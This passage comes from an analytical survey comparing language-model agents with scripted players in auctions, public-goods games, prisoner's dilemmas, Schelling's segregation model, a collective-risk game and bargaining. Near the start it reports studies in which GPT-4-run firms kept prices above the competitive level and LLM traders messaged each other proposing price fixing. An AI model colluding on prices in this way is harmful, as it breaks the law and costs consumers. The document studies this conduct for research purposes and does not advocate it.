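Firms can also compete by setting prices. Yao and colleagues cite *Algorithmic collusion by large language models* (2024), in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that firms run by OpenAI's GPT-4 charged more than the competitive equilibrium price.

Two firms may keep their prices high because each fears retaliation or because neither has found a more profitable price. Suppose each firm has no costs, and the number of units it sells is 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. In equilibrium both charge 4 and earn 32. If both charge 6, each earns 36, but either could earn 40.5 by cutting its price to 4.5 while its rival stayed at 6. As in the quantity game, forcing one firm to undercut the other for a round can separate the two explanations. The other firm would cut its own price and later return to 6 if it had been using the threat of retaliation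 to keep prices high, but it might not react at all if it had never looked for a better price.

The LessWrong post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes eight-round auctions between three buyers and three sellers, all language models that could message each other. OpenAI's o3 read the logs and rated each model's conduct for illegality. The share of games rated 7 or higher out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Many of the quoted messages plainly propose fixing prices. But the post gives no equilibrium price, so these figures do not show how far the deals moved prices away from equilibrium.

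In the quantity game, the agents departed from equilibrium and earned more, but in auctions, language models have departed from it and lost money. The usual test is a common-value auction, in which the object is worth the same amount to everyone but nobody knows that amount. Suppose each of five bidders has an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within 12 of the true value. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the five is on average 8 too high. If everyone bids their own estimate and the winner pays its bid, the winner loses 8 on average, which economists call the winner's curse.

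In equilibrium, bidders account for the fact that winning suggests an overestimate. Away from the ends of the range of possible values, each bids about 12 below its estimate, and the winner makes 4 on average. If all bidders subtract only 5 from their estimates, the winner loses 3 on average. The overestimate also grows with the number of bidders. The highest estimate is on average 4 too high with two bidders and 10 too high with eleven.

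In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o suffered from the winner's curse. Winners lost money in every version of the auction in which they paid their own bid. The curse was weaker when they paid the second-highest bid, as it is for people. However, this ordering need not reflect human-like skill. In the example above, bidders who always bid their own estimate would lose an average of 8 per win if they paid their own bid, but only 4 if they paid the second-highest bid, because the second-highest of five estimates is 4 too high on average.

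*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports similar losses for ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Both lowered their bids somewhat, but not enough when the valuation was high. Feedback on past auctions reduced the losses. The group was mixed, with simulated bidders and equilibrium bidders standing in for people, so the result does not show where a group of only ChatGPT bidders would settle. A scripted player's equilibrium bid is a best response to other equilibrium bids, but it was not always the best choice against aggressive language models.

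### The same model at opposite extremes

One game is not enough to tell whether a model plays equilibrium strategies. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, in several classic experiments. The models were small by current standards; the largest had 32 billion parameters. The study comprised 9,115 runs, usually 30 per model in the basic version of each repeated game.

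Two of the games lasted ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperating players earned 3 each, two defecting players earned 1 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 5 while the cooperator earned nothing. In the public-goods game, each of four players received 20 points per round and decided how many to put in a common pool. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every player, so the group received 1.6 points but the contributor lost 0.6. If the players know when each game ends, in equilibrium they defect in every round of the prisoner's dilemma and contribute nothing in every round of the public-goods game.

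| | Cooperation in the dilemma | Contribution, round 1 | Contribution, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 20–50% | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 50% | 99% |

Qwen3-4B defected in every round of the dilemma, as theory predicts, but gave away everything in the public-goods game, where theory predicts giving nothing. Qwen3-32B ended the public-goods game at the equilibrium but cooperated almost all the time in the dilemma. Testing either model in only one of these games could have led to the wrong conclusion about how it plays.

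The models also behaved differently from people. In the first round of the public-goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough runs contributed within ten percentage points of the human average, but none did by the last round. People typically start by contributing about half their endowment, then give less as others contribute less than they hoped. Seven of the models gave more over time, three did not change and only one gave less. In the prisoner's dilemma, no model's cooperation rate fell within the human range. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also found that every open model it tested cooperated at a different rate from people, with both fixed and changing partners.

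Scripts behaved more like people. One script, based on earlier experiments with people, gives more when others give more. Its contributions started at 48% of its points and fell to 7%. Another script, which learns to repeat choices that have scored well, cooperated in 42% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, within the human range. In these two games, replacing the scripts with language models would have made the simulation less like human play.

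Bin Tareaf also let players pay to reduce each other's earnings in the public-goods game. A selfish player who expects no benefit in later rounds would never pay for this. People do pay, and their contributions rise. Most of the models also paid, but final contributions fell in four of the nine models that could be compared, by as much as 53% of the points available.

Changes that would not affect a scripted player had large effects on some models. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points, from full cooperation almost to the equilibrium, though this does not show which part of the reasoning matters. Changes to presentation alone had a statistically significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, against 56 of 111 for changes to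 what the agents were told or how the experiment was set up. It is hard to know in advance which results will change with presentation.

### The same ending by a different path

The rules of some classic simulations make one kind of outcome very likely. In Thomas Schelling's segregation model, residents from two groups live on a grid. A resident is satisfied if a large enough share of its neighbours belongs to its own group, and otherwise it moves to an empty cell. Even a mild preference for neighbours from the same group can produce separate neighbourhoods. Once everyone is satisfied, nobody has a reason to move, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium for residents who care only about being satisfied.

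In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the rules in ten classic simulations with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-235B. The simulations included Schelling's and Sugarscape, in which agents with different eyesight and appetites gather sugar and inequality grows. The researchers ran each language model three times per simulation and the rules ten times. They scored each run by how closely its outcomes matched the average of the rule-based runs, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Averaged over the ten simulations, the rule-based runs scored 0.911 rather than 1 because they vary by chance. GPT-4o scored 0.898, DeepSeek-V3 0.900 and Qwen3-235B 0.885.

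These scores are less informative than they look. For Schelling's model, the score used only how many residents were satisfied at the start and at the end. The starting number comes from the random initial arrangement, before any resident has made a decision. The final number will be close to the maximum for almost any agent that stays when satisfied and moves when dissatisfied.

The score does not measure segregation, because a completely mixed population can score as well as one that has split into two separate districts. Suppose every cell is occupied, the two groups alternate like the squares of a chessboard, and residents want at least three of their eight neighbours to be like them. Away from the edges, each resident has four such neighbours, on the diagonals, so everyone is satisfied.

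For Sugarscape, the researchers measured the number of survivors, their average wealth and the inequality among them. These measures summarize the society's final state reasonably well, but a match would not show that inequality grew in the same way or for the same reasons. Averaging over ten simulations can also hide a large error in one of them. For example, the gap of 0.013 between GPT-4o and the rules could come entirely from one simulation in which GPT-4o scored 0.13 lower. Language models did fall well short in a tournament of fixed strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the rules leave almost nothing to chance.

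Zhang and colleagues did look at the path in Schelling's model. When the language model received only the numbers that the rule uses, it followed the same course as the rule, and all residents were satisfied by step 12. When it received a description of the neighbourhood in words, along with traits such as patience and a sense of the cost of moving, residents were slower to leave and were not all satisfied until step 18. The researchers report that both versions ended in full segregation. They describe this test as having 400 residents on a grid of 400 cells, which leaves no empty cell to move to, so one of those numbers is probably wrong.

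Statistical model checking is a more systematic way to compare paths. A program runs a simulation repeatedly until it can estimate a chosen quantity at every step with a set precision, then tests whether two versions differ at each step. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* to compare the original Schelling model with a version that included Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5. In both versions, the share of satisfied residents rose from about 65% to nearly 100% within 60 steps, and the tests found no difference.

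But only one resident used the language model, and only to judge which neighbours were like it. The model had to infer whether each neighbour preferred blue or red from the self-description "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". The ordinary rules handled everything else. With about 320 residents, a change in one resident's own satisfaction moves the overall share of satisfied residents by about 0.3 percentage points. The method allowed confidence intervals up to 10 points wide, so it could easily have missed the model's effect even if the model had been wrong every time.

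The researchers gave only one resident a language model because language models slow the simulation so much. Twenty simulations took 2 seconds with the original rules and 8,917 seconds with one language-model resident. At that speed, running the same twenty simulations with language models for all 320 residents, queried one at a time, would take about 33 days. The method would suit a population made up only of language models, but we can't tell from this experiment how one would behave.

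Agents that have to agree on a name may also reach the same outcome as scripted players by a different path. Bin Tareaf repeatedly paired 24 agents at random, and each proposed one of ten names. Agreement on any of the ten is an equilibrium. Ten of the twelve models tested usually settled on one name, as people and the standard script do. But they may have needed little negotiation, because copies of the same model tend to favour the same names from the start.

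To test this, Bin Tareaf gave each agent the names in a different order. With seven of the eight models, the agents still always agreed, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Even then, they were 2 to 28 times faster than the script. The agents reached the same kind of equilibrium as the script, but they started with an advantage that neither scripts nor strangers would have.

### Matching the total with different players

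Two populations can also have similar averages while the individuals in them follow different rules. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested this with a networked prisoner's dilemma that a large group of people had already played. Each round, every player chose one action to use with all its neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. The prompts called the actions GREEN and BROWN to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

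Theory and experiments suggest that people with fixed neighbours can sustain cooperation if its benefits are large enough compared with its costs. However, *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) reported that language models did not respond to fixed networks in this way.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared nine open-weight models on a grid-like network of 625 players, each with four neighbours. Cooperation levels differed widely between the models. For the rest of the study, the researchers used the model whose cooperation level was closest to the human average, a version of Meta's Llama 4, so its match with that average is partly a result of selection. They ran it on the grid and on an uneven network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each, keeping the neighbours fixed in some runs and reshuffling them every round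 in others. The spread is the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Network | People, average | People, spread | Llama 4, average | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven, fixed | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, reshuffled | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

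Average cooperation differed by 4 to 9 points between people and copies of Llama 4. In both groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the shape of a fixed network made little difference to total cooperation. Most copies behaved alike, while people varied much more in how often they cooperated, except on the fixed uneven network.

The researchers also compared both populations with a simple script in which every player cooperates with the same probability, set to the human average. This script matched the distribution of human cooperation rates better than Llama 4 did on the fixed uneven network and the reshuffled grid, but worse on the reshuffled uneven network.

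Llama 4 and people differed most in their decision rules. A person's chance of cooperating depends on their own last move and on how many neighbours cooperated in the last round. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues estimated the same relationship for Llama 4. On the fixed grid, its probability of cooperating after it had just cooperated typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points. After it had defected, its probability of cooperating changed in the opposite direction from people's as more neighbours cooperated. The curves were similar across twenty repetitions.

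Two populations can cooperate at the same rate but follow different rules, so their matching rates don't guarantee that they will respond alike to a change. Suppose everyone in one population cooperates 30% of the time whatever their neighbours do. In another, each player's probability of cooperating is 15% plus half the share of neighbours who cooperated last time. This population also settles at 30%, because 15% plus half of 30% is 30%. If an experimenter makes a fifth of the players in each population cooperate every time, the other players stay at 30% in the first population but rise to about 42% in the second.

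The total amount of cooperation, like average output in the quantity game, does not show whether play is at an equilibrium. With these payoffs, a player whose neighbours all defect earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects, so it has no reason to stop cooperating. Any arrangement in which no two cooperators are neighbours is therefore an equilibrium of a single round, and nearly half the players on a grid can cooperate in such an arrangement. But if a random 29% of players cooperated, about three quarters of those cooperators would have a cooperating neighbour and could earn more by defecting.

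## How do language models play against scripted opponents and partners?

Researchers can compute the best response to scripted partners exactly, so they can measure how much a model gives up by playing differently.

Huynh and colleagues tested five language models in the collective-risk game in October 2026. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20, all of the kind that companies might use to run many agents.

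### When is it worth paying?

As in the first section, six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, they lose their remaining units with probability p.

If each player pays 20, the pool reaches 120 and everyone keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. The two outcomes are equally good at p = 1/2, which Huynh and colleagues call the pivot. A group does best on average by paying nothing when p is below the pivot and exactly 120 in total when p is above it.

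The equilibria also change at p = 1/2. In an equilibrium that reaches the target, no player pays more than 40p, because anyone who did would expect to keep more by paying nothing and taking the risk. When p is below 1/2, this limit is below 20, so six players cannot reach the target of 120 and the only equilibrium is for nobody to pay. When p is 1/2 or higher, there are also equilibria in which the group reaches the target.

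A player that cares about its average payoff should therefore behave very differently at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. People did so in the experiment that introduced the game. Huynh and colleagues note that half of the games ended with a full pool when p was 0.9, but none did when p was 0.1.

### Cooperation that looks like good play

Huynh and colleagues first had each model play with five copies of itself, in ten games at each of eleven risk levels. Four of the five models paid about 20 units per player at every positive risk. Their average payments above and below the pivot differed by at most 0.2 units.

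Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the most regular model. It paid 2 in every round in 99.7% of its seats, and all 110 of its groups reached the target. Above the pivot, six players who each pay 20 in total are in equilibrium, and no group can do better. But Gemini also paid 2 per round at low risk, where this was a mistake. At p = 0.1, each seat kept 20 units, when it could have expected 36 by paying nothing. A script that pays 2 in every round would have produced almost exactly the same record, so Gemini's high-risk results alone don't show that it worked out the equilibrium.

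The other models made different mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing at zero risk and about 20 units at every other level, so its contributions depended on whether there was any risk but not on how large it was. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Its groups reached the target in only 2 of 110 games, but would have reached it in all of them if each player had repeated its ninth-round contribution in the tenth. Grok 4.20's groups always reached the target, usually by about the seventh round, and then contributed another 13 units per player.

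The success rate is a poor summary of this behaviour. Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but across all levels of risk Gemini lost 21% of the payoff it could have had and Grok lost 80%. Between p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, groups earned less than they would have in the worst equilibrium, where nobody pays, in 93% of Grok's games and all of Qwen's.

### One model and five scripts

Next, the researchers had one copy of a model play with five copies of the same script, without telling the model that its partners were scripts. One script always paid 0, one always paid 2, one always paid 4, and one copied the group's average. Each model played 50 games with each of the four scripts, spread over five levels of risk, for 1,000 games in total.

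When the scripts always pay 0, the pool can never exceed the model's own 40 units, so any payment it makes is wasted. Its payments are also wasted when the scripts always pay 4, because they put in 200 units without its help. When the scripts always pay 2, they put in 100 units, and the model's payments decide the outcome. Its best response is then to pay nothing below the pivot and 20 units above it. The same is true with the copying scripts, because they never moved away from 2.

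The table gives the average number of units each model paid, out of 40. Each model's average when playing with the copying scripts was within 0.1 of its average when playing with the scripts that always paid 2.

| | Scripts always pay 0 | Scripts always pay 2 | Scripts always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response below the pivot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best response above the pivot | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
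| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

The models played optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games. Paying a total of 20 was a best response in 300 games, and the models paid exactly that in 186 of them. In the other 700, the only best response was to pay nothing, which no model ever did. A script that paid 2 in every round would have played optimally in all 300 games of the first group, so the five models together did worse than this simple cooperative rule. Gemini did exactly as well as the script.

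The models did respond to their partners. When they played with the three scripts that always paid the same amount, the type of script explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments for every model except Grok. Luna came close to a best response when it played with generous scripts. The models barely responded to the risk, which explained at most 5% of the variation for the same four models, even including its interaction with the type of script. For a player that always gave the best response, the risk would explain half of the variation.

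Grok's payments depended mainly on its first move, which it made before seeing its partners play. It opened with 4 units in 103 of its 200 games and with 2 in the rest, then mostly repeated that amount. When its partners were scripted to always pay 4, it paid all 40 units after opening with 4 and about 25 after opening with 2.

A one-line script can reproduce most of these models' moves. "Pay 2 until the outcome can no longer change, then pay nothing" predicts 99% of Gemini's moves across all games with the basic prompt. "Pay 2, then nothing in the last round" predicts 94% of Qwen's, and "repeat your last move" predicts 86% of Grok's. When Huynh and colleagues fitted a more flexible rule to each model, removing the level of risk from its inputs did not make the predictions worse. However, these percentages are high partly because the games often put the models in the same situation. "Always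 pay 2" alone predicts 96% of Gemini's moves, so the fit is weak evidence of what Gemini would do in situations that the games rarely produced.

### Why did the models pay too much?

Perhaps the models were not trying to maximise their own payoff. As the first section showed, telling them that only their own cash mattered stopped most payments when the risk was zero. It had much less effect when there was some risk, as these average payments in self-play show.

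| | Basic prompt, p = 0.1 | Basic prompt, p = 0.9 | Goal stated, p = 0.1 | Goal stated, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.0 | 19.8 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the goal stated, only Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk. Its 7.7 units at p = 0.1 were still wasted, because none of those groups reached the target. The omission of the goal therefore explains much of Luna's behaviour, but little of Claude's or Gemini's at positive risk. Huynh and colleagues didn't repeat the scripted games with the goal stated, so the figure of 186 in 1,000 measures the models against a goal that their prompt hadn't given them. Some might have done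 better if it had.

The basic prompt also included the fact that the target amounted to 2 units per player per round, which might have suggested an equal split. When this hint was removed, no model contributed noticeably less, and Qwen contributed far more, about 35 units instead of 18. Qwen's groups then reached the target every time, but their average payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2.

Risk aversion is a better explanation for paying at low risk. A cautious player may prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40, although the gamble is worth 36 on average. Economists often describe such a player by assuming that the value it places on w units is w^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), where a higher γ means more caution and γ = 0 means none. The player prefers the certain 20 if

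20^(1 − γ) ≥ (1 − p) × 40^(1 − γ)

At p = 0.1, this requires γ to be at least 0.85. A player with γ of 1 or more would take the guaranteed 20 at any positive risk, as Gemini did when it played alongside the scripts that paid 2.

Risk aversion can't explain why models paid when playing with scripts that always paid 0 or always paid 4, because paying didn't make them any safer. It also doesn't easily explain why Luna paid much less at p = 0.1 after reading that only its own cash mattered. Reading that gives a cautious player no reason to start gambling, unless it leads the player to expect that the others will stop paying.

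A model that did not know its partners were scripts might also have paid in the early rounds, hoping they would join in. This explanation becomes less plausible as the game goes on. If the scripts had paid nothing for five rounds, the group could reach 120 only if everyone paid close to the maximum in all five remaining rounds, and after the sixth or seventh round it could not reach 120 at all. When the scripts always paid 4, the pool reached 120 by the end of the sixth round.

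Payments after that point are therefore the clearest evidence of a mistake, since no belief about the partners can justify them. Luna made none, and Gemini and Claude paid about 1 unit per game or less. Qwen paid another 12 units when playing with scripts that paid nothing and another 8 with scripts that paid 4, while Grok paid another 11 and 16, respectively. Exploration may therefore explain much of what Luna, Gemini and Claude paid, but not the late payments by Qwen and Grok.

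Qwen and Grok may have failed to add up the pool, because the prompt listed every past payment but not the total. Claude could evidently work it out. In the last round of self-play, 89% of its seats paid nothing if the pool was already full, compared with 12% if it was not. Qwen and Grok had little room for arithmetic, because the researchers used versions that do not reason before answering and the prompt told the models to output only their decision. Huynh and colleagues could have tested this explanation by printing the total in the prompt, but they did not. Arithmetic can't be Grok's only problem, because Grok also paid about 37 units at zero risk, where the total doesn't matter.

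### Right answers and wrong moves

Huynh and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the choice they faced. In separate calls that did not affect the game, they asked the model in one seat whether paying 2 in every round and reaching the target gives more cash on average than paying nothing and missing it. Claude was right every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. All three changed their answer as the risk rose from 0.1 to 0.9, but their payments in the same games changed by at most 1.2 units.

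In all 90 cases, Qwen answered that paying nothing was better, whatever the risk, but it still paid 18 units. A cautious player could give the same answers as Claude and still pay 20 units, because the question was about averages. Qwen's play is harder to explain, because it paid for nine rounds towards a target that, by its own answers, was not worth reaching, then withheld the last payment and missed the target.

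*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for the same kind of gap inside the models. The researchers had Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B play repeated two-player games with two actions, A and B. The scripted opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model could infer only from past moves. Their prompt, unlike Huynh and colleagues' basic prompt, stated that every player wanted to maximise its points, so an unstated goal cannot explain the results.

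The researchers recorded the numbers that represent each model's internal state just before it chose a move. They then trained a linear probe, a simple statistical readout, to estimate the opponent's strategy from those numbers, and they call this estimate the model's internal belief. In about 95% of games, the best response to that belief would have earned more than the model's own play did.

The 95% figure may overstate the gap because it counts a gain of any size. A model that chose the better action with 95% probability would still count as doing worse than the best response. The average payoffs are more informative. Llama 3.1 achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and acting on the decoded belief would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement. The gap also persisted when the researchers replaced each model's mix of actions with its most likely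 action.

It is less clear that the model itself held the belief. Sobotka and colleagues trained a second readout on the game's history alone, without the model's internal state, and it predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the first. This is expected, because the best estimate of a fixed probability of choosing A is roughly the share of the opponent's past moves that were A. A very short script that counted those moves and played the best response would therefore have beaten all three models, whether or not their internal states contain beliefs.

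Two other experiments more directly test the link between a model's beliefs about its opponent and its play. In the first, the researchers altered a model's internal state to push it towards a different belief, and its play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. In the second, they wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. The models' moves changed a lot but their payoffs did not consistently improve, so the models had trouble using the information even when they could read it.

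Part of the problem was that the models preferred the letter A, a bias that a scripted player has only if someone programs it in. When the best response was A, the models often chose it with more than 90% probability. When it was B, they chose it with a much lower probability that varied widely. The models still preferred A after the researchers swapped the labels.

The gap was smaller in newer commercial models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three. The results for Llama 3.1 may therefore be a poor guide to how the strongest current models play simple games, but a better guide to how they play when the choice is harder.

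### One partner who stops early

In mixed groups, one player's fixed habit hurts the others. If everyone has paid 2 units in every round, the pool holds 108 units before the last round, and the group needs 2 more from each player. In this position, Qwen paid nothing in 92% of its decisions and Gemini in 0.1%.

Groups made up only of Gemini players always reached the target, but when Qwen took one of the six seats, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok with one Qwen player succeeded in all 30, because they usually paid more than they needed to. Overpaying is wasteful in self-play, but it protects the group against an unreliable partner.

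Of the 385 mixed groups that missed the target, 323 contained Qwen. Huynh and colleagues calculated that 298 of these would have succeeded if Qwen had paid 2 instead of 0 in the last round and everyone else had made the same moves. Players paid simultaneously in the last round, so the others could not have reacted to Qwen's payment. But a Qwen that paid reliably at the end might also have played differently earlier, so the calculation shows how the groups failed but does not predict what a corrected model would do.

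Luna had the opposite problem: it responded to its situation, and its groups failed because of it. In the last round, it skipped its payment in 2% of cases when the group needed it, and in 53% of cases when the other five could complete the pool by paying 2 each. Skipping in the second case is sensible for one player among reliable partners, but it is risky when all six players are copies of Luna. If the pool stands at 110, for example, only one of the six can safely skip, and if each skips half the time, the chance that at most one does is 7 in 64, or about 11%. Luna's self-play groups reached the target in 92% of games when they were exactly on schedule before the last round, but in only 27% when they were ahead of schedule.

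Self-play can therefore overstate or understate how well an agent adapts. Gemini could have achieved its perfect record without weighing the risk or thinking about its partners, while some of Luna's failures came from a response to its partners that would have earned it money with other partners. To test whether an agent adapts, researchers have to change its partners and the stakes and see whether its moves change in the right direction.

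Luna also paid less when its partners were generous. It paid an average of about 19 units when playing with five seats of another model, but only 10.5 with five Grok seats. Claude and Gemini also paid less with Grok, mostly because they stopped when the pool was full. Everyone at a table faces the same pool and lottery, so whoever pays less has the higher expected payoff unless disaster is certain. At the tables they shared, Luna's seats earned an average of 14.5 units more than Grok's.

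### Which model would spread?

If people notice which agents earn more and switch to them, the mix of models will change. Huynh and colleagues simulated this by treating each model as one strategy in an empirical game. A randomly chosen agent compares its average payoff with another agent's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to copy the other. New models arrive rarely enough that each one takes over or disappears before the next arrives.

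When the whole population was a single table of six agents, Qwen did best at all three levels of risk tested (p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). At p = 0.9, the resulting populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. When the population had 30 agents, who met at randomly drawn tables, Gemini took over almost completely at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, while Qwen still won at p = 0.1.

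The payoffs at p = 0.9 explain the difference. Six Gemini agents at one table earn 20 each. If Qwen replaces one of them, Qwen earns 9.5 on average and the five Gemini agents earn 9.2 each. Qwen earns slightly more than the others, so they tend to copy it when there is only one table. In a population of 30 with one Qwen agent, a Gemini agent shares a table with Qwen only 5 times in 29 and earns 20 the rest of the time. It therefore averages about 18.1, far more than Qwen's 9.5, and has no reason to copy Qwen.

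In these simulations, a population can move towards better play even though no agent learns. Which model wins depends on which models are available. Without Qwen, Luna wins at the single table at every risk tested, and without Gemini, Luna wins in the larger population at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9.

### Opponents that react

The scripts in the collective-risk game never reacted to the model, since even the copying scripts always paid 2. Games against such scripts test whether a model can respond to fixed behaviour, but not whether it anticipates retaliation or keeps to a shared pattern, which two-player repeated games can test.

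*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, by Akata, Schulz, Coda-Forno and colleagues, is an early example from 2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. Three language models of the time played one another in 144 games with two options per player, for ten rounds each. The researchers then examined two games in more detail, one in which the models did exceptionally well and one in which they did relatively poorly. In these games, the models also played against simple hand-coded strategies designed to resemble human players more closely.

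The researchers illustrate their method with Battle of the Sexes, which shows why scripted players are useful. Both players want to choose the same option, but they prefer different ones. Suppose matching on the first option gives player 1 ten points and player 2 seven, matching on the second gives them seven and ten, and failing to match gives both nothing. Two copies of a model that always picks the first option on the list will match in every round, which looks like perfect coordination. If the model instead plays as player 1 against a script that alternates between the options so that each player can get its favourite half the time, it averages 5 points per round. It could average 8.5 by alternating with the script.

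Tournaments put an agent against many scripted opponents. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros had language models compete with classic strategies. Huynh and colleagues summarise the finding as "distinct strategic fingerprints", meaning the models had recognisably different styles of play.

A high tournament score is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems, because it depends on who else entered. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation earns each player 4 per round, mutual defection earns each 3, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns nothing. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 40 and one that always defects earns 32. Against an opponent that always cooperates, they earn 40 and 50. If the field has one opponent of each kind, the defector wins by 82 to 80. Adding a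 second tit-for-tat player makes the cooperator win by 120 to 114, even though neither agent adapts to its opponents. Reporting the score against each opponent separately, next to the score of the best response, is more informative.

Language models struggle most against opponents that look for weaknesses. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested language models against rational and adversarial opponents in auctions, markets and public-goods games simple enough that the researchers could calculate the equilibria. The models conceded too much, gave way under strategic pressure and were vulnerable to anchoring, in which an opponent's opening figure pulls later offers towards it. They often reached inefficient outcomes, even in simple games.

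Games against fixed scripts can fail to reveal such weaknesses. Grok's overpaying did not help the scripts that always paid 0, because Grok could not fill the pool alone. But it would help a single opponent playing with five copies of Grok. If each copy paid about 35 units, their average in self-play at low and high risk, the five would contribute about 175, so an opponent with this information could pay nothing and keep all 40 of its units.

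## Does bargaining in words end in the same deals as scripted bargaining?

In bargaining, one side makes an offer, and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. Theory predicts a single deal for one simple version of the game, which gives researchers a precise standard for judging any player. Most comparisons of language models with scripted players use more complicated games and need other standards. In several of these comparisons, the models exchange structured offers with little or no free conversation.

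### A game with one predicted deal

Two players divide a pot worth 1. Player 1 proposes a split. If player 2 accepts, they take their shares and the game ends. Otherwise the pot shrinks and player 2 proposes a split, and they alternate until one accepts. The discount factor d is the fraction of the pot's value that remains after each rejection. At d = 0.9, half the pot is worth 0.5 in the first round and 0.45 in the second.

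Call the proposer's share x. A player who rejects an offer becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth only dx now. That player will therefore accept dx but nothing less, so the proposer offers exactly dx and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − dx, which gives x = 1/(1 + d)

At d = 0.9, the first proposer keeps 1/1.9 of the pot, or about 0.526, and the other player gets 0.474. They agree at once because waiting would shrink the pot.

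This derivation assumes that every proposer gets the same share. The economist Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that no other outcome is possible. Let M and m be the highest and lowest shares a proposer could get in equilibrium. A responder never accepts less than dm, so M is at most 1 − dm. A responder always accepts more than dM, so m is at least 1 − dM. Subtracting gives M − m ≤ d(M − m), and since d is below 1, M and m must be equal.

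The proof needs a stricter notion than Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 2 always insists on 0.8 and player 1 always gives in. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if player 1 offered 0.75, player 2 would do worse by rejecting it, because 0.8 in the next round is worth only 0.72 now. Rubinstein's result requires a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player plays a best response at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

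The predicted split depends heavily on patience and deadlines. If the players have different discount factors, d₁ and d₂, player 1, who proposes first, gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). This share is 0.714 when d₁ = 0.9 and d₂ = 0.8, and 0.357 when the two factors are swapped. If both factors are 0.9 but offers stop after ten rounds, player 2 makes the last offer, and working backwards from it gives player 1 a share of 0.343. With eleven rounds, player 1 makes the last offer and gets 0.691.

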